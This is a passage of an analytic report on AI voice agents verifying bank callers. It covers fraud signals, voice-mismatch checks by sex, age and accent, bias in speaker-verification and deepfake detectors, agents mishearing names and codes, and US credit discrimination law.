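Other signs can point to fraud without any belief about how the customer should sound. Pindrop describes a man who tried to send $1,900 from a credit union member's account. He answered the knowledge questions and correctly read back two codes, which he had tricked the member into texting him. He took 28 seconds to produce the first code. Before giving the second, he asked how long it would stay valid, then asked for a bathroom break and was gone for 80 seconds. He was also calling from a different number from the one that received the codes.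 An agent working only from a transcript with timestamps could notice all these signs.

### Impostors who change how they sound

In the example, the impostors' voices are fixed, but a male impostor who knows that the bank listens for a mismatch can avoid one. He can choose accounts held by men, ask a woman to make the call, or alter his voice.

Altering a voice is now cheap. *What your voice gives away*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, notes that cloning tools are sometimes free. It also covers research on disguising a speaker's sex to protect privacy, a technique impostors could also use. Pindrop says fraudsters already use digital tools to mask their age, sex and accent. It found evidence of voice manipulation in 952 (23%) of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls to nine financial institutions. That broad category includes replayed recordings, so the share of callers who were hiding their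 sex or age is unknown.

If 23% of the impostors of the other sex disguised their voices successfully, the likelihood ratio would fall from 18.5 to about 14.5, and at 90% it would fall to 2.8. If all of them did, the ratio would be 1, because the software would flag impostors and genuine customers at the same rate. In every case, the bank would still flag about 26,970 genuine calls, because honest customers have no reason to disguise their voices.

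Some impostors won't try to match the expected voice, so the ratio may never reach 1. Those who do try are likely to be the organised ones, who call many banks and try for larger sums. A bank that measured the ratio in 2024 would be unwise to rely on that measurement now.

### Asking a general audio model whose voice it is

A bank with a direct-audio agent might hope to avoid demographic expectations by giving the agent an earlier recording of Mrs Nowak and asking whether the caller is the same woman. This task is called speaker verification, and Thebaud and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can do it.

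The researchers used VoxCeleb1, which has more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. They gave six models pairs of clips and asked whether both came from the same speaker. They prompted each model to first describe the speakers' sex, accent, tone, rhythm and speed, then answer yes or no with a confidence score from 0 to 100. They calculated equal error rates from those scores. They repeated the test on a hard list, in which both speakers in each pair are the same sex. For comparison, they ran ECAPA-TDNN, a system built only for speaker verification.

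| System | Equal error rate, original list | Equal error rate, hard list | Sex correct | Accent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 38.9% | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.0% | 45.4% | 98.0% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 47.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 44.3% | 92.2% | 85.0% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 43.6% | 43.9% | Never stated | Never stated |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32.9% | 31.5% | 77.3% | 59.1% |
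| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.9% | 1.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4o audio did best of the general models on the original list, but its error rate rose steeply on the hard list, probably because it had been getting many of the easy pairs right by telling a man's voice from a woman's. When both speakers were the same sex, it had few other cues to use. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite show the same pattern.

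The other three models don't. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi were close to chance on both lists. Gemini 3 Flash usually named the speaker's sex correctly, but this seems to have barely improved its results. Audio Flamingo 3 gave no usable score for 76% of the pairs, so its figures mean little.

The test may have made the models look worse, or more reliant on coarse traits, than they are. The prompt told them to reason from sex and accent, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would do so unprompted. The scale had 101 steps, but no model used more than 16 different scores, so the measurement was crude. Newer models may also do better. Still, the gap between 38.9% and 1% is too wide for a better scale to close.

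A bank that relied on such a model would make two kinds of mistake. The model might well accept a woman who had stolen Mrs Nowak's details, because the thief's accent would also be roughly right. It might also reject Mrs Nowak herself if it misclassified her deep voice as a man's. The agent would log both decisions as voice verification, although the model had done little more than check a demographic expectation.

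Equal error rates convert into likelihood ratios, so these systems can be compared with the sex mismatch. At the threshold where both error rates are 38.9%, 61.1% of impostors and 38.9% of genuine customers get a verdict of "different speaker", a ratio of 1.6. For ECAPA-TDNN on the hard list, the ratio is about 103. In the million-call example, that system would flag 990 of the 1,000 impostors and about 9,590 genuine callers, so 9.4% of its flags would be right. That share is five times the share for the sex mismatch, and the system would catch almost twice as many impostors. The figures depend on the bank having an earlier recording, phone audio being as clear as an interview, and nobody having cloned the customer's voice.

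The two kinds of system can work together. Thebaud and colleagues fed ECAPA-TDNN's numerical summary of each voice into TinyLLaMA, a small language model, and trained it to answer the same question. The combined system's equal error rate was 1.9% on the original list and 2.2% on the hard one. With the same input and training, a larger model, Ministral3, had much higher error rates of 14.8% and 21.0%, and the researchers could not explain why. A bank that wants its agent to judge whose voice it is hearing should therefore give it the result of a dedicated system, and test the combination.

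Dedicated voice-recognition systems can also rely on a speaker's sex. Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-gate*, describe a "demographic shortcut" in which a system learning to tell speakers apart exploits the link between sex and identity. They also found that some voice features carry information about both, so removing the traces of sex can make the system worse at recognising people.

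### A young voice on a very old customer's account

A voice mismatch is most likely to be a useful sign of fraud when it concerns age. Suppose Mrs Nowak is 88, and a caller who sounds about 25 gives her name, answers every question and asks to move her savings. Most people would want the agent to hesitate, and the evidence partly supports them.

Older people's accounts are a likely target for takeover. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) draws on people who asked the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US charity, for help. Among victims aged 65 and over, account takeover accounted for 70% of cases where someone had misused their information. Among those aged 18 to 24 it was 21%, and thieves more often opened new accounts in their names. People convicted of aggravated identity theft in the US were 38 on average, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. So an impostor claiming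 to be an 88-year-old customer will probably be decades younger than the customer.

Fraud by relatives strengthens the case for treating a voice mismatch as a warning sign, because relatives can pass the other checks. They know the maiden name and the old address, and they may be able to reach the phone that receives the code. TechTarget's *Voice biometrics for CX detects customer age, fraud* reported in 2020 that a firm managing retirement funds had told Nuance, a maker of voice software, that children or grandchildren committed 30% to 40% of the financial fraud against its account holders. The firm believed that much of this fraud goes unreported because victims don't want to send their relatives to jail. Nuance's product could warn staff that a caller was not in their sixties, seventies or eighties.

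Relatives' share is lower in broader figures. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, analysed 155,415 reports of suspected financial exploitation of older people, filed between June 2022 and June 2023. About 20% involved theft by someone the victim trusted, most often an adult child. The other 80% involved scams, and most of those reports mentioned a stranger taking over an account. Pindrop puts "familiar fraud", in which the attacker exploits a personal connection, at 7% of fraudulent calls to insurers. None of these figures measures how often a relative phones and pretends to be the customer.

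A voice mismatch could be strong evidence of fraud if a bank flagged only large gaps in age. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of customers over 80 for people under 50, and 70% of the impostors on their accounts sound under 50. Both percentages are guesses for a favourable case. The likelihood ratio would be 70, but even then, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 6.5% of the flags would be right, and the rest would fall on genuine customers.

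Small mismatches are much weaker evidence of fraud. Nuance did not publish its accuracy, but an executive told TechTarget that the error was in "double digits" for customers between 60 and 65. Mrs Nowak's real age, 68, is only a little above that range. Biometric Update also reported in 2017 that Pindrop's researchers had found that voices age at different speeds. A healthy 70-year-old may therefore sound 55.

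Some young people who call about an older customer's account are helping that customer. A daughter who says she is calling for her mother is not an impostor, and the agent can ask her to show that she has authority to act. If she says "I'm Teresa Nowak" to save time, with her mother beside her, she is an impostor by definition. Flagging her would then count as correct in the arithmetic, even though it would prevent no loss.

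The age cue is therefore useful when fraud by relatives is a known problem, the customer is very old, and the bank has no earlier recording of her voice. If the bank has a recording, speaker verification addresses the same risk without the agent having to guess how an 88-year-old woman should sound.

### What a name predicts about an accent

There is much less support for using accent, because most bank records have no field for it. An agent that expects a particular accent has to infer the customer's origin from their name, then the accent from that origin. No public study appears to measure how well a name or an account record predicts how a customer speaks.

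Each step loses information. Mrs Nowak may have been born in Kraków, or in Chicago to Chicago-born parents, or she may have taken a Polish husband's name. The Bryans on the Citibank compensation list show how a surname ending can mislead at the first step. You can guess someone's origin correctly and still not know how old they were when they moved, or whether they ever did.

The accent scores in Thebaud and colleagues' table don't fill this gap. The researchers checked each answer against the celebrity's nationality, so the scores measure how well a model connects a voice with a country, and they don't measure anything about names. They also overstate the models' ability, since 64% of the speakers were American and a model that always answered "American" would have been right that often.

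Whatever the missing numbers turn out to be, a likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of genuine customers who show the sign. Suppose 40% of a bank's customers with Polish surnames have no Polish accent. If an agent treated the lack of a Polish accent as a sign of fraud in this group, the ratio could not exceed 2.5, even if every impostor lacked one. For a sex mismatch, the limit is about 37, because the software misjudges the sex of only 2.7% of genuine customers.

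Fraud investigators sometimes notice accents. Pindrop describes a global retailer that was receiving tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month, many from callers whose similar accents suggested an overseas ring. But the callers also followed nearly identical scripts, changed numbers every few calls and paused for 10 to 20 seconds before answering. Known fraudsters called about ten times a month. These patterns identify the ring more precisely than the accent, which honest customers may share. Conviction data also don't suggest that identity thieves are mostly foreign, since 80% of those convicted of aggravated identity theft in the US were citizens, although people who live in the US may be easier to prosecute there.

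Without a voice to compare it to, a name is even weaker evidence of fraud. Everyone who calls about Mrs Nowak's account gives the name Teresa Nowak, whether or not it is theirs, so on any one account the name has a likelihood ratio of 1. The name could matter only if thieves attacked accounts under some names more than others, and a bank can study that directly from attempts on its accounts. Pindrop sells a service that it says can predict which accounts criminals are targeting up to 60 days before a takeover attempt.

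### What vendors sell and don't publish

Several companies sell software that estimates a caller's age or sex, often as part of a larger anti-fraud product, so a bank may have bought this feature without asking for it.

Pindrop lists "Demographics Detection", which estimates age range, "biological gender" and language. Phonexia's fraud-prevention page includes questions about a caller's sex and age range. Phonexia also sells a tool that chooses a team or script based on the caller's sex, using as little as three seconds of speech. According to Biometric Update, ID R&D's call-centre product compares voices with a watchlist of fraudsters and also estimates gender and age. In December 2025, the same outlet reported that Behavioral Signals offers demographic analysis alongside its software for detecting synthetic voices.

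VoxEQ comes closest to selling a check for voice mismatch. Its chief executive presented better age estimates as a way to stop account takeover, and said poor accuracy was doing too much harm to customer experience at banks. Speech Technology's *VoxEQ Perfects Age-From-Voice Prediction* repeats the company's claim to be twice as accurate as its rivals but gives no error rate. In September 2025 the call-centre firm TTEC Digital added a VoxEQ product to its platform for financial companies. TechIntelPro's *TTEC Digital, VoxEQ Partner for AI Voice Fraud Detection in CX* (2025) says the product can identify impostors even among first-time callers and stores no voiceprints. The software can't be doing speaker verification on first-time callers, because it has no earlier recording of them, but the announcement doesn't say how far it relies on age and sex.

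None of these companies has published the two percentages that make up the likelihood ratio. The best public evidence that a mismatch helps detect fraud is a story in Pindrop's 2025 report about a fraudster who kept ringing a large US brokerage to reset customers' passwords. The caller passed the knowledge questions every time "despite an apparent demographic mismatch", and then sent wires, often for tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that acted on the mismatch might have stopped the first call. On later calls, the brokerage could instead have recognised the fraudster's voice, since the same person was ringing several times a day.

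One such story can't show how many genuine customers sounded equally unlikely that week. A bank could find out by running the software on its recordings of calls later confirmed as fraud and of a random sample of genuine calls. It would keep only the calls that had passed its other checks, then compare how often the mismatch appeared in each group. Pindrop has already examined 4,215 confirmed fraud calls for altered voices, and the same recordings could supply the percentage for fraud calls.

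## Which genuine customers are wrongly rejected

In the million-call example, a bank that flags voice mismatches wrongly flags about 26,970 genuine calls. These errors are more likely to affect the same customers repeatedly than to be spread at random. If they were random, a customer who called once a month would be wrongly flagged about once every three years.

An agent can also turn away a genuine customer even if it has no expectations about how she should sound. A speaker-verification system may fail to match her to her own recording, a synthetic-voice detector may classify her voice as synthetic, or the agent may mishear her name. These errors have different causes and affect different people, so a bank that logs them all as "failed verification" won't know which one to fix.

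### Voices that don't fit the record

The example's 2.7% error rate won't be the same for everyone. As Qu and colleagues explain, sex affects pitch and resonance, so software that guesses sex from these cues is most likely to be wrong about women with low voices and men with high ones. Oestrogen doesn't raise a trans woman's voice once puberty has deepened it. Women's voices tend to deepen after the menopause, men's may rise in old age, and disorders of the vocal folds can lower a voice or make it rough.

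The software can also classify a voice correctly and still raise a false alarm when the customer's record is out of date. For example, a trans man whose voice has deepened may not yet have changed the title on his account.

Suppose the software wrongly flags half of the genuine calls from 0.5% of callers and 2.7% of those from everyone else. Both the group's size and its error rate are assumptions. The group makes 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine calls, and the bank flags about 2,500 of them. It also flags about 26,840 of the other 994,005. The bank therefore flags the group's calls about 18 times as often as other customers' calls, and they account for 8.5% of all false alarms. Overall accuracy on genuine calls falls only from 97.3% to 97.1%, so a bank that tracks only the average would not notice the problem.

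For these customers, a flag is no evidence of fraud. The software flags half of their own calls and half of the calls from impostors who claim to be them, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For a customer whose voice the software misreads on every call, the ratio is 0.5, so a flag makes fraud less likely. If Mrs Nowak's deep voice always triggers a flag, the bank should worry about a call in her name that doesn't trigger one.

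### One threshold for every voice

Speaker verification should be fairer to Mrs Nowak, because it compares her voice with her own earlier speech. But Qu and colleagues note that systems commonly use one score threshold for everybody. This works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that a given score is equally strong evidence whoever is speaking.

Suppose a system scores each call from 0 to 100 and the bank passes anyone who scores at least 55. In the invented figures below, scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

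| Group | Average score of genuine customers | Average score of impostors | Genuine customers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| C | 80 | 50 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

The system distinguishes genuine customers from impostors equally well in all three groups. Each group has an equal error rate of 6.7%, but at a different threshold: 55 for A, 45 for B and 65 for C. With a single threshold of 55, the bank rejects nearly a third of group B's genuine customers and leaves group C poorly protected against impostors. Reporting only the equal error rates would hide these differences.

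Accents can shift scores in this way. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) tested systems trained mostly on American and British speakers on 159 men from nine countries, all speaking English. The systems separated same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs about equally well for every accent, but were badly miscalibrated for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents.

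The Indian-accented men were in the position of group C. When two recordings came from different Indian-accented men, the scores were too high, and a basic system accepted 8.6% of these pairs, roughly ten times the rate for American-accented men. An impostor with an Indian accent would have had a much easier time getting into another Indian-accented man's account. The harm was weaker protection against impostors rather than wrongful rejection of genuine customers.

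Fixing unequal protection against impostors may cause a bank to reject more genuine customers. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 65 would give group C the same protection that group A had, but the bank would reject 31% of group A's genuine customers and 69% of group B's. Estevez and Ferrer instead gave each nationality equal weight in training and used a better calibration method. False acceptances for Indian-accented men fell to 0.5%, close to the American figure of 0.3%, but false rejections rose from 5.6% to 10.8%, compared with 7.6% for the Americans. They suspect that the remaining gap reflects the particular speakers they chose, since each group had fewer than 20. The improvement disappeared when they left Indian speakers out of the balanced training data, so a bank can't assume that a system balanced for some accents will work for others.

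Later tests by nationality found larger gaps in false rejections. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (Chouchane, Busch and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems on speakers of nine nationalities, with one threshold per system. German speakers had the highest false rejection rate on all five. ECAPA, a widely used design, rejected 6.34% of genuine pairs from German speakers and 0.23% from British speakers. Indian speakers again had few false rejections, and their false acceptance rate was above each system's average.

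These results come from only eight speakers per nationality. With 276 pairs of recordings for each speaker, a single German whose recordings failed to match about half the time could account for all of ECAPA's 6.34%. Nationality is also only a rough guide to accent. The test is good evidence that one threshold can treat speakers very differently, but not that Germans in general are wrongly rejected more often.

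The finding that accents mainly affect calibration may not hold more widely. *OpenSVBench* (2026), which evaluated 18 systems, reports an average equal error rate of 24.8% on its accent and dialect tests. This rate is calculated with a separate threshold for each test, so poor calibration between tests can't explain it. The systems had trouble telling these speakers apart. Average error rates were lower, between 15% and 18%, on tests with short recordings, poor channels or distant microphones. But the tests use different collections of speech, some much harder than others, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

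### Sex, age and a frightened voice

Differences between the sexes are small in the best recent systems. Qu and colleagues built one to reduce them and tested it on pairs of speakers matched for sex and nationality. With the same threshold for both sexes, it rejected 0.96% of genuine pairs for men and 1.07% for women. It accepted 3.80% of impostor pairs for men and 4.49% for women, so women's accounts were slightly less well protected. Removing one part of the training method reversed the gap in false rejections, to 1.03% for men and 0.95% for women, which suggests that neither sex will necessarily be wrongly rejected more often.

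Noise may widen the gap between the sexes. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that equal error rates for men and women differed by an average of 0.9 percentage points on clean recordings, and by 1.2 to 4.9 points under nine noise conditions of varying type and level. Neither sex did worse on every model. However, the noisy tests had about a ninth as many trials as the clean ones, and smaller samples tend to produce larger differences by chance. The results give a bank reason to test on noisy calls, but they don't show how large a gap it will find.

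The same experiments suggest a problem for anyone who calls in distress. A customer usually records her voice when she is calm, but she may next need the system just after someone steals her purse. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were in a neutral voice, and 25.6% when the earlier one was neutral and the later one fearful. Actors performed the emotions, and five of the 12 models had no training in recognising speakers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank.

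People with speech disorders may have even more trouble. Kamel and colleagues reported an average equal error rate of 31.8% on recordings of dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because of a nerve or muscle problem. They had no properly matched comparison, so they could not say how much of this came from the dysarthria and how much from the recordings or the weaker models.

A customer's voice changes after she records it. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes experiments in which scores varied systematically with the difference in age between the two recordings being compared. A customer who recorded her voice fifteen years ago may therefore be harder to match than one who did so last month. A bank can reduce this problem by asking for a new recording every few years.

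The other problem is that some groups are scarce in the training data. In *Improving Fairness in Speaker Recognition*, Fenu, Medda and colleagues (2021) used a public collection whose English part had 3,960 men under 40 but only 425 women over 40. Training the systems on equal numbers from each group spread errors more evenly across the groups and kept the systems accurate. However, the older group began at 40, so we can infer little from this result about how such a system would treat Mrs Nowak, who is 68, and even less about a customer of 88.

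### Genuine callers who sound synthetic

Flagging a customer's voice as synthetic is a more serious accusation than failing to match it, because it implies that someone is attacking the account. Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured how often five detectors wrongly flagged genuine speech. They tested AASIST, a well-known detector, and four versions of another classifier, each using a different representation of the sound. They set each detector's threshold on one set of recordings and tested it on another.

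| Detector | Genuine women flagged as synthetic | Genuine men flagged as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 27.9% | 35.8% |
| Constant-Q transform | 35.7% | 27.1% |
| Log-spectrogram | 28.2% | 28.9% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| WavLM | 11.0% | 9.6% |

Even the best of these detectors would wrongly flag about one genuine caller in ten as synthetic, which is far too many for a bank that takes a million calls. A more lenient threshold would flag fewer genuine callers but miss more synthetic voices.

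Women did worse on three of the detectors and men on the other two. It is unclear which sex AASIST flags more often. A follow-up paper by the same three researchers, *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, reports a gap of 7.8 percentage points for AASIST on the same data, but in the opposite direction, with women flagged more often. The gap is almost the same size in both papers, which suggests a sign error in one of them. A bank couldn't tell from these results which of its customers AASIST would inconvenience.

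Training data can determine whether a detector makes more errors on women's voices or men's. *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured equal error rates by sex for five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and five trained on CodecFake, with four designs common to both groups. All five trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher error rates for women, by 0.5 to 12.6 percentage points. All five trained on CodecFake, in which about 81% of the recordings are of women, had higher error rates for men, by 0.3 to 4.7 points.

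The two collections also differ in other ways, including the kinds of synthetic speech they contain, so this comparison can't show that the balance of the sexes caused the reversal. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this balance directly by training 384 detectors on nine mixtures of male and female speech, from all female to all male. For 31 of 32 methods of producing synthetic speech, the sex with less training data had the higher error rate. Some speakers may have appeared in both the training and test recordings, which could make the detectors look more accurate than they are but is unlikely to have created this pattern.

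Training on equal numbers of men and women doesn't always remove the gap. In that experiment, it nearly did so for detectors that worked from log-spectrograms, but left most of the gap in those built on WavLM, a model already trained on a large body of other speech. The bank therefore needs the detector's error rates, not just the vendor's assurance that the training data was balanced.

There is less evidence on accents. Fursule and colleagues cite earlier studies that found disparities by accent, but none of these four papers tested for them. El Kheir and colleagues compared 23 languages. Among detectors trained on CodecFake, the gap between the easiest and hardest languages was 25 to 31 percentage points, and German had error rates of 29% to 36%. These results are a concern for a bank that serves customers in several languages, but they don't show how detectors would treat a German customer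 speaking English to a British bank.

Some genuine customers speak through a machine. A person who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may use a device that reads their typed words aloud, perhaps in a copy of their former voice. A perfect detector of synthetic voices would flag every one of their calls even though the caller is genuine, so improving its accuracy would not help them. The bank has to treat a synthetic voice as a reason to check further, and give these customers a way to pass.

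### A separate threshold for each group

If women's scores run lower than men's, one remedy is to give each sex its own threshold. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule and colleagues did this with two synthetic-voice detectors. The gap in false-alarm rates between the sexes fell from 7.8 to 3.6 percentage points for AASIST and from 5.4 to 1.4 points for the other detector. Overall accuracy stayed the same, and neither detector needed retraining.

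In the later experiment with 384 detectors, Fursule and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting thresholds, including one that used the correct answers. None changed the average gap in equal error rate, which stayed at 1.317 percentage points. Moving a threshold trades false rejections for false acceptances within a group, but it can't separate scores that overlap. When one sex had dominated the training data, setting thresholds by sex made the detectors' error rates less equal.

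The system must first decide which group the caller belongs to, which is difficult in practice because it has only two sources of information.

The agent could choose a threshold based on the sex on the customer's record. It would then have judged Miss A by the threshold for women, which the vendor would have set mostly using voices higher than hers. An impostor could also learn which sex had the more lenient threshold and target those customers' accounts.

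The bank could instead guess the caller's sex from the voice. Software with the example's error rate would give 2.7% of callers the wrong threshold, and the errors would fall most heavily on people whose voices it already misreads. Even if the bank adopted separate thresholds to be fair, it would have built most of a voice-mismatch check, because comparing its estimate of the caller's sex with the customer's record would take only one more line of code.

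Accent is harder still, because the groups have no clear boundaries. A woman who grew up in Kraków and has lived in Leeds for thirty years may not fit with either Polish or Yorkshire speakers.

Changing the training avoids most of these difficulties. Qu and colleagues used estimated sex labels to train their system but didn't need them to compare two voices, and they kept a single threshold. Estevez and Ferrer's balancing method similarly uses nationality labels only in the training data. A bank that buys its system usually can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for each group's false rejection rate at the threshold the bank will use.

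### Names and codes that agents mishear

An agent can reject Mrs Nowak without judging her voice. If it hears "Novak" and the verification code requires an exact match, she fails. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) isolated this problem by asking AI agents only to ring a simulated customer, request a missing detail and record it exactly. These ideal customers answered what the agent asked, spelled accurately and corrected mistakes.

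An agent that worked in text passed all 200 tasks. Four direct-audio agents passed only 14% to 41% of them under all three test conditions (ordinary audio, heavy noise, and a caller who interrupted and restarted). Results varied greatly with the kind of detail.

| Detail | Tasks passed under all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
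| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |

A date of birth is therefore a much safer question than an email address, at least when the concern is mishearing. In ordinary audio, the agents captured 64% of easy details and 44% of hard ones, such as rare names and long or confusing codes. The names in the test came from US records, so a name common in Warsaw could count as hard, and its owner would fail more often for that reason alone.

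Success also depended on the caller's voice, with a gap of 15 to 28 percentage points between the best and worst of five synthetic voices, depending on the agent. Across the agents, a voice called Mildred did significantly better than those called Priya, Mamadou and Arjun, but not significantly better than one called Wei. One synthetic voice can't represent everyone who shares its accent, and Ray and Barres warn against reading the results as differences between groups of people. The agents checked more when a detail was difficult or unfamiliar, but none checked more often with the voice it understood least.

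When agents misheard a detail and tried to verify it, they ended up with the right answer in only 24% to 37% of cases. Some agents repeated the mistake or invented a new answer.

Earlier tests pointed to the same weakness in complete customer-service calls. In Ray and colleagues' *τ-Voice*, a wider range of accents cut the share of retail tasks that OpenAI's system completed from 71% to 60%. It hurt xAI's system badly but barely affected Google's. All three were direct-audio agents, so a bank can't assume that giving the model the audio itself will solve the problem.

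Bogavelli and colleagues gave the simulated callers in *EVA-Bench* French accents. Task completion fell by an average of 10 percentage points across the seven transcript-only agents, and by 17 for the worst affected. None of the three direct-audio agents became significantly less accurate. *τ-Voice* used different accents and models, and it also changed the caller's personality along with the accent, which may account for some of the losses it found. Together, the results suggest that the effect depends on the product, so a bank has to test the one it means to buy with the accents its customers have.

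For agents that work only from a transcript, transcription errors are the likely cause of wrongful rejections. Bogavelli and colleagues found a very strong correlation (0.93) across seven such systems between how accurately they transcribed names, codes and dates and how many tasks they completed. Those that transcribed fewer than 70% of these details correctly completed 37% of tasks, against 60% for the others. Seven systems are too few to prove that transcription errors caused the difference, though it would be unsurprising if they did. Many of these agents also failed to respond when callers spelled something out, as customers do when they realise the agent has their name wrong.

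Verification makes this worse by asking for several details at once. When Ray and Barres required three, the agents got all three right in only 53% of calls. If an agent locks an account after three failed attempts, as the utility company's did, and each attempt has an independent 53% chance of succeeding, it would lock out about 10% of genuine customers. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that mishears "Nowak" once is likely to mishear it again. Code that accepts sound-alike spellings would lower the figure.

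### The fix that costs 25 seconds

Many of these rejections are avoidable. Ray and Barres also gave the agents a fixed routine: ask for the detail, either have the caller spell it or read it back to the caller, correct any errors and confirm. Success in ordinary audio rose by 15 to 37 percentage points, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

In a further test, software checked each detail as the agent submitted it and let the agent retry the ones that were wrong. This raised the share of calls with every detail correct from 64% to 82%. A bank can't copy this directly, because telling callers which answer was wrong helps impostors who are guessing. The simulated bank in *VAmoS Bench* forbade it for that reason. Reading back the caller's own answers reveals only what the agent heard. A bank that bans agents from reading out account details before verification should make clear that they may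 still do this.

The spelling routine applies to everyone, so the agent doesn't have to decide whose accent is difficult. But it lengthens millions of calls that would have gone well. A customer who calls once a month would spend about five extra minutes a year spelling things. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would otherwise reject her, so a bank should count rejections caused by mishearing separately from those caused by suspicion.

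### How small delays add up

An extra check for voice mismatch seems to take much less of customers' time. If the check takes 30 seconds, the average customer who calls monthly loses about 10 seconds a year. Even a customer whose voice the software misreads half the time loses only three minutes a year, less than she would lose to the spelling routine.

An extra check may take only thirty seconds, but it gives a genuine customer another chance to fail. The customer may have left their phone at home, or the agent may mishear the code. Suppose genuine customers fail 5% of extra checks. Over a year of monthly calls, an ordinary customer has a 1.6% chance of being refused at least once after a voice mismatch. For a customer whose voice the software misreads half the time, the chance is 26%. Over ten years, these chances rise to 15% and 95%.

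The harm a refusal does depends on why the customer rang. If she wanted her balance, she can look it up or try again tomorrow, but if she was trying to stop a thief using her card, she may lose money. Miss A, who was abroad, had to buy a new flight home. A customer who can't easily travel, or whose nearest branch has closed, may have no practical way to show her ID in person.

The same customer can also face more than one of these errors. A Polish woman with a deep voice might trigger a voice mismatch and then fail the extra check because the agent mishears her surname. If the bank's fraud software counts failed verifications as a warning sign, that failure would make her next call look more suspicious, even though she answered every question correctly.

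Some customers will stop ringing. They may ask a relative to call for them, which creates the mismatch the bank is looking for, or put off reporting a problem until they can get to a branch. Their calls no longer appear in the bank's records, so its false rejection rate goes down.

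## What the law allows

No statute in the United States, Britain or the European Union deals specifically with an agent that compares a caller's voice with the sex or age on an account. General rules on discrimination and personal data apply instead, and the same check can be lawful on one call and unlawful on the next. A firm can work out its position by asking five questions:

1. Which service did the customer ask for?
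2. Which characteristic does the check use or affect?
3. Was that characteristic a reason for treating the caller worse?
4. If it wasn't, does the rule still reject more genuine customers in one group than in others?
5. Can the firm justify the difference?

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the US, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Direct discrimination is usually unlawful even when there is a good reason for it.

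### US credit accounts

If Mrs Nowak's lost card is a credit card, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers her call. The Act forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, the CFPB's detailed rules under the Act, defines an applicant as anyone who has requested or received credit, so a cardholder of twenty years still counts. It covers every aspect of an applicant's dealings with the lender, including the lender's investigation procedures.

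The Act doesn't apply if the customer has lost a debit card, although an agreed overdraft on the same account is credit. The Act also covers some firms that aren't ordinary lenders. Credit means a right to defer payment, for services as well as loans, so a utility that bills customers for electricity they have already used is a creditor, though it is exempt from some of the rules.

Under Regulation B, a creditor discriminates if it treats an applicant less favourably than others. An agent does this if it blocks a card because the caller sounds male and the customer is recorded as "Mrs". An agent that only asks her for more proof also discriminates, on the approach the CFPB took to Citibank. A separate paragraph (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) forbids creditors to consider sex or national origin "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. The CFPB's 2026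 changes on indirect discrimination amended a different paragraph. US banks must identify new customers by collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number, but the rules do not require them to assess how the customer sounds.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine increases its liability. That reasoning could also apply to a bank that defends its check as even-handed because it stops high-voiced men as readily as low-voiced women. Courts often borrow from employment law in credit cases, but they don't have to.

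The closest credit case is *Rosa v. Park West Bank* (2000). Lucas Rosa, whom the court described as male, went to a bank in women's clothes to ask for a loan application. An employee looked at Rosa's photo IDs and refused to give Rosa the form until Rosa went home and changed to look more like one of the pictures. A federal appeals court revived the claim after a lower court dismissed it, because the bank might have treated a woman dressed as a man better. The judges left open whether the employee had an innocent reason. Their comparison would help a bank that stops both sexes equally, but *Bostock* (2020) weakens that defence.

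The bank also needs to know the customer's sex, which a lender usually isn't allowed to ask about. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a US banking regulator, lists limited exceptions, such as collecting the information to monitor compliance. A lender may invite applicants to choose a title if the form makes clear that this is optional. A bank that compared voices with those titles would be using an optional answer as evidence against the customer.

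The law on age is less clear. The Act's general ban includes age, but the paragraph against considering sex or national origin doesn't mention it, and some credit-scoring systems may lawfully use it. Those exceptions concern whether someone will repay, so they do little to justify a bank's rule about young voices on very old customers' accounts. The bank would do better to argue that the check protects the customer. A court would then have to decide whether delaying an 88-year-old to protect her savings treats her less favourably than other customers.

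### When nobody told the model to do it

The Act applies fairly clearly to a written rule about voice and sex. It is harder to apply to a model that learned the same pattern in training, because nobody at the bank chose that pattern.

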